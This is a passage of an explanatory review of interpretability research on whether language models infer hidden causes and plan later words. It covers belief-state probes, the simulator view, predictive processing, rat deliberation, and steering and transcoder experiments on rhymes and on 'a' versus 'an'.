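Someone who could read the output distribution would detect the random draw, because "an" would have a probability of either 0 or 1 in each run. An ordinary forward pass has no random step anyway. But the last two processes produce the same text and the same probabilities, so only the hidden states can distinguish them. This is why researchers have run experiments on how real models handle "a" and "an" internally.

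### Belief states

Computational mechanics, a theory of what optimal prediction requires, makes the idea of weighing hidden causes precise enough to test. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can never be sure of the state, but can assign a probability to each one. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities the *belief state*.

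If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the machine, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability the observer gave to $x$. Dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one.

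A simple example is a sequence that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence starts gives each position a probability of one third. After seeing "0, 1", the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After "1, 0", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token therefore has a one-half chance of being 0 in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-quarter chance of being 0 in the second.

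Next-token probabilities therefore leave out information that an optimal predictor needs. The belief state supplies it with just three numbers, which determine the probability of each of the more than one million possible 20-bit continuations.

Earlier mathematical work implies that a recurrent network, which passes a single state from token to token, must keep everything relevant to the whole future in that state to predict the next token as well as possible. Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that the same is true of transformers, because a transformer can access all the earlier tokens.

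Shai and colleagues' first test used a machine with three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's final-layer activations, a vector of 64 numbers, reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on held-out inputs, and it failed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. For this machine, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the network might have been representing only those probabilities.

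The second machine emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and those between next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine all the layers to find this pattern. The last layer represented the belief states poorly, which makes sense because only the next-token probabilities matter there.

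These systems had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the networks use the belief states or update them by anything like the rule above. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses the second question and finds that attention modifies the ideal updates.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the test to six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study, without training them on the task. The predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between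 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the language models' hidden states held more information about the belief states than next-token probabilities could account for.

Balcells and colleagues then changed the belief state at the last ten positions, and the output moved towards the probabilities that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, but every belief state contains the next-token probabilities, and that part could have caused the shift. They leave open whether the rest of the belief state affects the model's later predictions, which matters most for the inference view. They had also picked machines that the models could predict well.

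Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, reach a less favourable conclusion from similar experiments. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, probes could read the belief state from the earliest layers. But on machines whose hidden state must be tracked over a long stretch, replacing the model's whole hidden state in those layers did not change the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B the belief state was readable, but the interventions failed entirely. Of the candidates, a weighting of the last few tokens had the strongest effect on predictions. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use such short windows to approximate optimal inference instead of carrying it out step by step.

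Predicting from a short window need not involve hidden causes, since a table with one entry for every possible window could hold good probabilities. Balcells and colleagues' own measurements partly support this. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues reply that the model's hidden states contained better predictions than its output did. The two papers disagree about whether the network maintains a running belief or rebuilds a rough one from recent tokens, but nothing in either paper requires the network to represent separate continuations.

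Letter sequences generated by an artificial machine are also very different from prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short passages while steering it at every token along one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone.

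An ideal observer with access to the steered model's probabilities could identify the current direction 76% of the time. A probe on the smaller transformer identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and recovered the full belief state with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring scored 52% and 0.41 on the same passages. Most of the success therefore came from recognising each direction's traces in the text, and knowing which direction tends to follow which added only a little.

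### Many possible speakers

In ordinary text, one of the most important hidden causes is who is speaking. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that models like GPT-3 can simulate any of the characters who might have produced the text so far, but aren't themselves characters with their own views. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise this account, the model learns, with varying accuracy, the processes that generate text, and so indirectly learns about the world.

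Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed the idea in *Role play with large language models* (2023), which describes a chatbot as keeping open many characters that fit the conversation. Their best example is the game of twenty questions. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes or no to each question, and reveals the object at the end. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

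This works like the article example on a larger scale. Each answer rules out some objects, just as writing "a" rules out "accountant", and the rest stay possible. The changing reveal is evidence that the network didn't select one object at the start and rely on that selection. If it had, the output distribution would be concentrated on that object, and the new reply would nearly always name it again. But the variation doesn't show that the network represented each possible object during the game. It might have represented only "small grey animal" and produced "mouse" when the reply required a name.

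Belief states could make the simulator account more exact. Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users as separate parts of the process that generates the data, so a model has to work out both which user it is dealing with and what state that user is in. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to interacting agents, with beliefs inferred from a history of actions and perceptions. Nobody can yet compute the correct belief state for an ordinary conversation, so the experiments above can't be repeated directly on one.

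### Predictive processing

Some philosophers think human minds work by prediction too. According to *predictive processing*, a theory that Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have done much to develop, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Higher levels of processing send predictions down, and lower levels send back the errors. The brain gives more weight to errors it treats as reliable. It can reduce error by changing its model of the world or by acting on the world. Hohwy emphasises inference inside the brain, while Clark gives the body and its surroundings a larger role. A language model that only receives text looks more like Hohwy's version.

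In these accounts the brain handles rival hypotheses, but a person may be aware of only one. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people usually see one image for a few seconds and then the other. In 2008 Hohwy, Andreas Roepstorff and Karl Friston explained this as the brain settling on one hypothesis, which leaves the other eye's input unexplained until the rival hypothesis takes over. A next-token distribution can give two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 without settling on either.

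Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models largely fit *active inference*, the branch of this work that treats perception and action as two ways to reduce prediction error. They think the main gap is that a model gets little feedback about the effects of what it writes. They also point out that a model's output becomes part of its input with nothing to mark it as the model's own. Once the decoding rule has picked "a", the network uses it as evidence about the noun, just as it would if a person had typed it.

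Critics, including Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, reply that living things learn their models by acting in the world, which grounds those models in a way that text can't. Kulveit and colleagues think this difference is a matter of degree. The difference has little bearing on whether a forward pass sums over possibilities, because an ungrounded model could do that too.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares language models with people to argue that a training goal doesn't describe the process it creates. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and predicting sensory input shaped their brains, but someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction and doesn't feel as if they are predicting anything.

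His example from a language model is how Claude predicts a line break. Claude represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and compares this with the maximum line length by something like a rotation. This is much more complex than looking up which token usually follows the last one. But the position in a line is a single quantity, so the example doesn't show a network weighing several possible continuations.

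### Probabilities without represented alternatives

One could object to the inference view that a system can assign probabilities without representing the individual possibilities. A program might store its estimate of a stranger's height as an average of 170 cm and a typical spread of 10 cm. We can use these two numbers to calculate the chance that the stranger is between 181 and 182 cm tall, but nothing in the program stands for that possibility. Many predictive-processing models store beliefs in this form, as a best guess and its precision. Similarly, a network might give "a" a probability of 0.60 without anything in it that stands for possible continuations such as "lawyer" or "teacher".

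*Predictive minds can think* (Rappe, 2022) similarly suggests that thoughts may seem to consist of separate concepts because we experience and report them in language, even if the brain doesn't build them by joining concepts. Rappe compares this to a complex musical tone, which mathematical analysis can split into a unique set of simple waves even though those waves aren't separate stretches of the sound.

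The comparison helps with probes, which can recover a belief state even if the network has no separate part for each hidden state. It works less well for the output, because an article's probability of 0.60 could be the sum of 0.35 and 0.25 or of 0.50 and 0.10. If researchers can recover the weights of "lawyer" and "teacher" before the model writes the article, the network's activations must contain more than the article's probability.

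Psycholinguists have a version of this problem with *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which many of them use to predict how long readers take over the word. In the article example, the surprisal of "a" is $-\ln 0.60$, or about 0.51. Reading "a" also changes the weights of the three nouns from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0, 0.58 and 0.42. A standard measure of the size of such a change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives

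$$0.58 \ln\frac{0.58}{0.35} + 0.42 \ln\frac{0.42}{0.25} \approx 0.51$$

When each hidden alternative fixes which word comes next, a word's surprisal equals how much a reader's beliefs about the alternatives would have to change after reading it. This holds whether the alternatives are nouns, sentence structures or meanings. Some researchers count this as an advantage, because they don't have to decide what readers represent. It also means they can't use surprisal to find out what readers represent.

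Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, warn against treating language models as interchangeable just because their probabilities agree. They used about 3,000 unfinished sentences that people had completed, such as one about a man who hated bees and feared encountering a "hive", "swarm" or "nest". The final probabilities that GPT-2 and Pythia-160M gave to people's answers correlated at 0.92. But the logit lens, applied to each layer, showed that the answers gained probability gradually in Pythia and jumped sharply at the last layer in GPT-2. For a sentence about Easter Island, an early layer of Pythia ranked strings of brackets highest, while GPT-2's first layer already favoured "the" and "a".

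Some of this difference may come from the lens, which is unreliable in early layers. Pythia also uses separate sets of vectors for reading tokens in and for scoring them, while GPT-2 uses one set for both. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the contrast, so the two models may differ more in how they store words than in how they select them.

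## The view that the model generates and compares candidate continuations

On the deliberation view, the network represents words such as "lawyer" and "teacher" before it writes them, and these representations affect what it writes next. On the inference view, both words can contribute to the probability of "a" without the network representing either.

The view has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the network selects some later words early and chooses the words in between to fit them. For example, a model might write "an" because it has already selected "accountant". In the strong form, the network forms several candidates, evaluates them and selects among them, as a poet might try both "rabbit" and "habit" as a rhyme for "grab it" and keep whichever gives the better line. The weak form requires only one candidate, so evidence for it may not settle whether the strong form is true.

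Most published claims are about the weak form. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) claim it for Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, mainly for small grammatical choices. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) claim it for some short programs that Google's Gemma-2-2B writes, but not for a couplet it completed. Both papers build on a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Nainani and colleagues, that study showed that the model stored "rabbit" and "habit" as candidate rhymes before it wrote the line. Storing two candidates is closer to the strong form, but it isn't the same as comparing them.

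The wording of these papers sometimes goes beyond what their experiments show. Nainani and colleagues introduce planning as the use of "intentional processes" to guide the text towards a goal, but their formal test does not involve intention. They also write that Gemma "deliberately planned" towards wrong answers and selected badly among competing plans. In one such case, the version of Gemma without instruction tuning had to write a program for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10 and so on), whose formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, but it wrote $1+2(n-1)$. It had sparse features that promoted the "2" of the correct formula and others that promoted the minus sign of the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. So features for two different later tokens were present, and the minus-sign features helped cause the error. But suppression would have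 the same effect if two learned tendencies were pulling the output in different directions and the model never evaluated either formula.

### Why training might reward planning

The main argument for the deliberation view is that training rewards accurate predictions, and a model that can work out where a writer was heading will predict the words leading there more accurately. Writers often choose words with later ones in mind. Someone writing a couplet, for example, often has the second rhyme in mind before starting the line, and picks the earlier words to lead up to it.

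This view works best where a later word determines an earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen use the example "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1." The choice between "is" and "are" depends on the answer, so to predict "is" with confidence, a model has to do the subtraction one word before it outputs the result.

Rhyme is a looser constraint, and the benefit of planning for it is small. Suppose half of all writers aim for "rabbit" in the line after "grab it", and as a result "hunger" is the second word of 1% of those lines, compared with 0.1% of lines of verse in general (invented numbers). A model that takes the likely rhymes into account can give "hunger" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001. This lowers the loss by 2.3 when "hunger" comes next, but that happens once in a hundred lines, so the average reduction at that position is only about 0.014. Other words that often lead up to "rabbit"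 would each add a little. At the end of the line, raising the probability of "rabbit" from 0.001 to 0.5 reduces the loss by 6.2 every time the line ends that way.

A model can get the large reduction in loss without planning, because under teacher forcing it is given the human writer's lead-up to "rabbit" and only needs to find a word that rhymes and fits. Hanna and Ameisen make the same point about "an" before "accountant", and suspect that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing the loss. If so, planning should appear piecemeal, in larger models first and in common constructions before rare ones.

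The argument is much weaker for open prose. An essayist may know what the next paragraph will argue, but few of the words before that paragraph depend on its exact wording. Even when a later word is certain, it may not affect the next word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", another of Hanna and Ameisen's examples, the network may well represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas", but the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was. For most words in an essay, the broader context that the inference view describes helps prediction far more than specific later words do.

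Inferring a writer's plan also differs from making one. If half the writers aim for "rabbit" and half for "habit", pretraining discourages a network from settling on the better rhyme at the start of the line, just as it discourages fixing the most likely noun before "a" or "an". Pretraining therefore provides some incentive to represent several candidates with their probabilities, and discourages choosing one before the text rules out the others.

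In reinforcement learning the model writes the whole line itself, so a badly prepared rhyme can lower its reward. For this reason, Hanna and Ameisen expect models trained on their own output to face more pressure to plan. That seems plausible for the weak form, but a model could earn the reward by settling on one good rhyme without comparing it with any other.

### What counts as planning

Nainani and colleagues define planning for a later token $y_m$ through two tests on a sparse feature. First, when they apply the logit lens to the feature's direction, $y_m$ must rank among the top few tokens. Second, when they subtract that direction from the hidden state at an earlier position and let the model write on from there, the next token must change, at least one token between it and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must disappear from the text. They call the case improvisation if the feature affects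 the output only immediately before $y_m$. They leave a case undecided if $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or if the subtraction produces nonsense.

Removing the model's "rabbit" features at the start of the line would make it write a different line if it plans for "rabbit", but would change at most the last word if it improvises.

The second test is less demanding than it looks because a model reads its own output. One changed token often changes everything after it, so $y_m$ may disappear only because the later text is different. The evidence linking the feature to $y_m$ then comes mostly from the logit lens. Nainani and colleagues report features that passed both tests although only one of their top ten words was a future token and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. The test can also miss a plan at first. If the model would begin the line with "His" for either rhyme, removing "rabbit"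 won't change that word.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. The model must have a representation of a later word or concept that causes it to write that word or concept, and the same representation must cause it to write a context that "licenses" the word, meaning one in which the word fits. Any change to the words in between must therefore prepare for the later word. The representation of "Austin" fails the second condition because it doesn't cause the model to write "is". Hanna and Ameisen also don't accept a probe's success as evidence of planning, since a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and such a model has nothing to plan.

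They describe the second condition as reasoning backwards from a goal, which again suggests more than the condition requires. A learned link through which "accountant" raises the probability of "an" would satisfy it. Both definitions concern a single later word, so a model could meet either one every time without representing a second candidate.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* includes comparison in its definition, which it takes from control engineering. In model-predictive control, a controller predicts the results of possible action sequences over a limited period, carries out the first step of the best one, and repeats. By analogy, a "branch-aware" language model keeps several plausible futures available before it commits, "comparing candidates rather than greedily following a single line". This is the strong form of the view, but the experiment measures whether hidden states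 share more information with an unused correct path than with a wrong one. That tests whether the alternative is present, not whether the model compares it with anything. The paper asks whether the model "considers" alternatives, though it also says that shared information isn't a direct measure of planning.

### Rats at a maze junction

The strong form of this view has a biological model. Rats sometimes stop at a junction in a maze and turn their heads back and forth between the arms, which researchers call *vicarious trial and error*. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place, so researchers can estimate a rat's location from which cells are firing.

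Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded cells in part of the hippocampus while rats ran mazes with T-shaped junctions. As a rat decided which way to turn, the location estimated from the cells' activity moved ahead of the animal, first down one arm and then down the other.

In *Spatial encoding in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus is related during deliberation*, Hasz and Redish (2020) describe deliberation as simulating the outcomes of possible actions, valuing those outcomes, and selecting the action with the highest expected value. The sweeps suggest that a rat is imagining both options, but they are evidence only of simulation. To look for a connection with value, Hasz and Redish recorded from the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex at the same time in six rats. The maze rewarded left turns,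 right turns or alternating turns, and the rule changed without warning about every 30 laps, so the rats couldn't rely on habit.

When the hippocampus represented a goal location, the prefrontal area's encoding of reward increased within the same theta cycle, which lasts a fraction of a second. This fits the idea that the rat recalls a goal and then evaluates it. However, the two areas didn't always represent the same goal, and Hasz and Redish note that it is still unclear how the brain uses such valuations to choose an action.

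Later recordings also suggest that the brain can alternate between representations of options without deliberating. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports that activity in the rat hippocampus switched constantly between representing two upcoming paths, at 8 Hz. Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures* contrasts this regular switching with Johnson and Redish's sweeps, which seemed to accompany more deliberative behaviour. The switching grew stronger as the rats approached the junction, but it didn't appear to control directly which path they took, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*.

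Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with hippocampal lesions chose less accurately in a task where the rewarded location kept changing. This is only indirect evidence that the sweeps guide choice, because a lesion removes much more than the sweeps, including some of the animal's memory for places. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, describe the sweeps as appearing early in learning and disappearing soon afterwards, as the choice becomes a habit, so the same animal can solve the same maze with or without them.

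In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) warns against assigning the rat's mechanism to language models. A sweep unfolds over time, while the layers of a network are successive steps in a calculation, so a pattern across layers isn't necessarily a sweep. A network also doesn't have to alternate between candidates, since a hidden state with thousands of dimensions can represent two words at once along different directions. The absence of alternation therefore wouldn't count against the deliberation view.

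### Content, computation and guidance

Sion separates three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "planning": that the system holds information about possible later states (*content*), that it constructs, updates or organises that information (*computation*), and that the information helps cause the choice (*guidance*). Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. An animal or a network could use stored predictions of where each option leads, without simulating anything when it chooses. It could also hold information about an option without that information affecting what it does.

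The two forms of the deliberation view need different evidence on each point:

| | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Content | One later word is present before the model writes it | At least two candidates are present in the same forward pass |
| Computation | No particular process, since a learned association could supply the word | The network evaluates each candidate, and the evaluation changes with how well the candidate fits |
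| Guidance | Changing the representation changes the later word and the words that lead up to it | Changing the evaluation of one candidate can change which one the model writes |

To test for content, Sion proposes changing an option that the model doesn't choose while keeping the model's choice, and as much else as possible, the same. Researchers should then see a matching change in what they read from the hidden states. They also have to rule out simpler explanations, because a probe that can identify the chosen option may identify the other by elimination. To test for computation, Sion suggests varying how much search a task requires and looking for matching changes inside the network, though this can only show that the results are compatible with a given process. To test for guidance, researchers have to intervene on the candidate itself. Failing to find candidates is also limited evidence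 that there are none, since the probe may not be sensitive enough to detect them.

If researchers found that the model represents "habit" alongside "rabbit", and could make it switch to "habit" by strengthening that representation, this would show that the two words compete for the output. The strong form of the view also requires the network to compute how well each word would complete the line, and this measure must be distinct from how strongly the network represents the word.

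## Whether words planned for later shape the words before them

The weak form of the deliberation view is easier to test than the strong form because it concerns a single later word. Researchers have mostly tested it on rhyming couplets and on short phrases such as "an accountant". In both, a later word constrains an earlier one.

### Reading later words early

The first evidence came from reading hidden states without changing them. In 2023, Pal and colleagues recovered the token after next from a single hidden state of GPT-J with up to 48% accuracy, compared with about 20% using a table of word pairs. At such a short distance, much of this accuracy may come from completing phrases already begun, such as "New York City".

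Zhichen Dong and colleagues looked much further ahead in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025). They trained small probes on hidden states at the end of a prompt to predict properties of the whole response, including its length and which character a story would introduce. But a prompt can make such properties predictable without any planning. Asking for a recipe leads to a longer answer than asking for the name of a capital city, and a story that starts in a forest is more likely to include a fox than one that starts at sea.

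Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated one of these tests and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence with a new animal in it. A probe on the last hidden state of the prompt then had to tell which of the four most common animals the model would write. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. (This score penalises both missed and mistaken identifications, and its maximum is 1.)

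They then replaced the hidden states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice of animal depended on that position, the model should have written the other animal. Every model they tried did so in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original animal. This test does not rule out a choice stored at several positions, since the rest of the prompt stayed the same. But the words before the animal also showed no sign of being chosen to fit it. In "a small, curious fox", the adjectives would suit a cat or a squirrel equally well.

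Couplets give a clearer signal than ordinary text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two in 14 open models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common tokens. In couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break, yet in the largest models a probe at the line break predicted it far better than guessing common tokens would. It also beat a probe at the first word of the new line, which would be odd if the network only accumulated information as the text got longer. The difference between the two positions grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. In the other two families, the largest models showed a clear difference, but models of up to 8 billion parameters did not.

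Ma and Rui point out that the probe may succeed at the line break simply because the network attends strongly from there to the last word of the first line. If that word is "fright", the hidden state will contain information about the sound "-ight", and a probe can guess "night" from it whether or not the model uses that information.

### The "grab it" couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the best-known intervention on a planned rhyme in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Anthropic notes in a shorter account, the second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first line.

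To see where "rabbit" came from, Lindsey and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes the input $h$ of an MLP, converts it into a long list of feature activations $z$, most of which are zero, and predicts the MLP's output $\hat{y}$ from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

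Here $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. In the cross-layer version, a feature also contributes to the outputs of later MLPs. If researchers hold the attention weights fixed at their values on the prompt, each feature's direct contribution to every later feature becomes linear and easy to calculate. They can then graph which features led to which words. The graph misses any feature that works by changing where the network attends.

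At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with other rhymes much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The two versions differ from the fourth word on, where "like a starving" leads up to an animal and "a powerful" leads up to a habit. Lindsey and colleagues also injected a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", and the model then wrote "green" instead of a rhyme.

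Lindsey and colleagues tried such injections on 25 poems. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the injected word appeared in the new line 70% of the time, and that injecting it at positions other than the line break had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the model planned no word or the transcoder had no feature for the word it planned.

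The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is more informative than the 70% figure. If the model improvises, it writes whatever tends to appear in lines that follow "grab it". But suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the second line, even though the first line stayed the same and both words rhyme with it. A defender of improvisation could reply that "rabbit" was active only because carrots go with rabbits, and that suppressing it made the model write less about animals. That wouldn't explain why an injected "green" replaced the rhyme, although injection is weaker evidence of what the model does by itself.

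In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that all this rests on a small number of persuasive examples from one model that nobody outside Anthropic can examine. Researchers at Anthropic have since reported a similar result in a newer model, with a more delicate method. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they used the Jacobian lens to replace "fight" with "light" in the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and "coming fight" became "morning light". Because the two words rhyme, the swap kept the rhyme and changed only which word would complete it, and the adjective changed to match. One example can't establish a success rate, and the effect here reaches only one word back, less far than in "like a starving rabbit".

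### Articles and verbs that depend on the next word

It is hard to say which earlier words a given rhyme requires, because a couplet can be written in so many ways. The choice between "a" and "an" before a given noun is easier to score. Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", that should each lead to one particular noun. They recorded which article Qwen-3 models wrote next.

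All the models did well on nouns that take "a", the more common article. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Accuracy on "an" improved at 4 billion parameters and again at 8 billion, and exceeded 80% at 14 billion. When the smaller models failed, they had usually still found the answer. In a similar task about animals leaving a group, small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

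Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the intended noun and were already active at "is", before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had got it right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had got it wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. For nouns that take "a", neither change made much difference, presumably because the model writes "a" by default and needs the noun only to switch to "an".

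Hanna and Ameisen tested whether this result could arise without planning. The direction for "accountant" might point partly towards "an" and so raise the score of "an" directly. When they changed the noun features while holding all the model's other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, and multiplying the noun features did harm about as often as good. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, and the graphs contain such features that promote "an". The network might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where they found similar results.

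The ability varies by language. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no Qwen-3 model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. Few features for the noun were active in advance, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, the noun determines the measure word in front of it, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the noun features of two sentences, the largest model they tested wrote the other sentence's measure word in 52% of cases, but the test used only ten sentences.

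Maar and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions whose obvious answer was a noun, such as "eye", and steered a hidden state near the end of the question towards another noun, such as "heart". Steering towards a noun that takes "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering towards a noun that takes "an" did the reverse. Steering changed the nouns themselves less reliably. On these questions, it produced the new noun much less often than questions that called for that noun did.

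In a small additional experiment on Gemma-3-27B, Maar and colleagues tried to separate steering's effect on a later word from its effect on the word before it. One prompt said that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and asked how many were left. The answer began with "Now there". Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt and didn't steer, the model never continued with "1", so on this prompt steering affected the number by some route other than the verb.

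The check is good, but it used an unusually favourable prompt. Across all test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the answer to 1 only about 9% of the time.

### Rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues also ran the broadest test on couplets. They had 105 first lines for each of ten sounds, and used 85 of them to calculate a steering vector. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, one averages the hidden state at a chosen position over the lines that end in each sound, and takes the difference:

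$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}}\right)$$

They added this vector at one position in a new first line, then let the model write the second line normally. When they added it at the last word of the first line, most models rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the old one. The rate was much lower only for the models that were worst at rhyming.

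Words in the middle of the line changed too. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B ordinarily favoured "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it favoured a line ending in "sun and rain". To check whether such changes prepare for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again with nothing to rhyme with. In all 23 models, the new word still had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. In steered lines, the new word had the new rhyme sound about as often as it had the original sound in unsteered lines.

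This is good evidence that the rhyme influences the words before it, but weaker evidence that the model has selected a particular word. Steering at the last word of the first line is similar to replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt, and the improvisation account also predicts that a line after "pain" will contain different words, including more words that lead up to "rain".

Another experiment by Maar and colleagues came closer to testing whether models plan for a single word. They steered two Gemma models towards either "night" or "light" after a line that ended in "tight", which rhymes with both. Steering changed the probability of the intended word by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Both effects were smaller than those of steering towards a whole rhyme sound. They suggest that planning for a specific word may appear only in larger models.

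Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in couplets. Their largest model with a transcoder, Qwen-3 14B, rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Its features suggest that it mostly looks up the rhyme near the end of the second line. At that point, features that mark the approaching end become active and direct attention to the end of the first line, where other features represent the sound to match. The network copies that sound forward and promotes words that fit. When they strengthened the end-of-line signal early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two words too soon. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

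Hanna and Ameisen also replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before it changed more than random sampling would explain. However, these changes didn't clearly prepare for the new rhyme. When they removed the last word from the original and altered lines and steered the model towards the new sound again, it was about equally likely to complete either line with the new rhyme.

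In a few couplets, the model did have features for a specific word before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". Strengthening such features in ordinary children's stories sometimes produced a phrase leading up to the word. Even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, interventions worked at the line break. Ma and Rui tested whether the same is true of open models. They took pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the hidden states at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results for four of the models, with all layers copied at once and 20 samples for each of five pairs.

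| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
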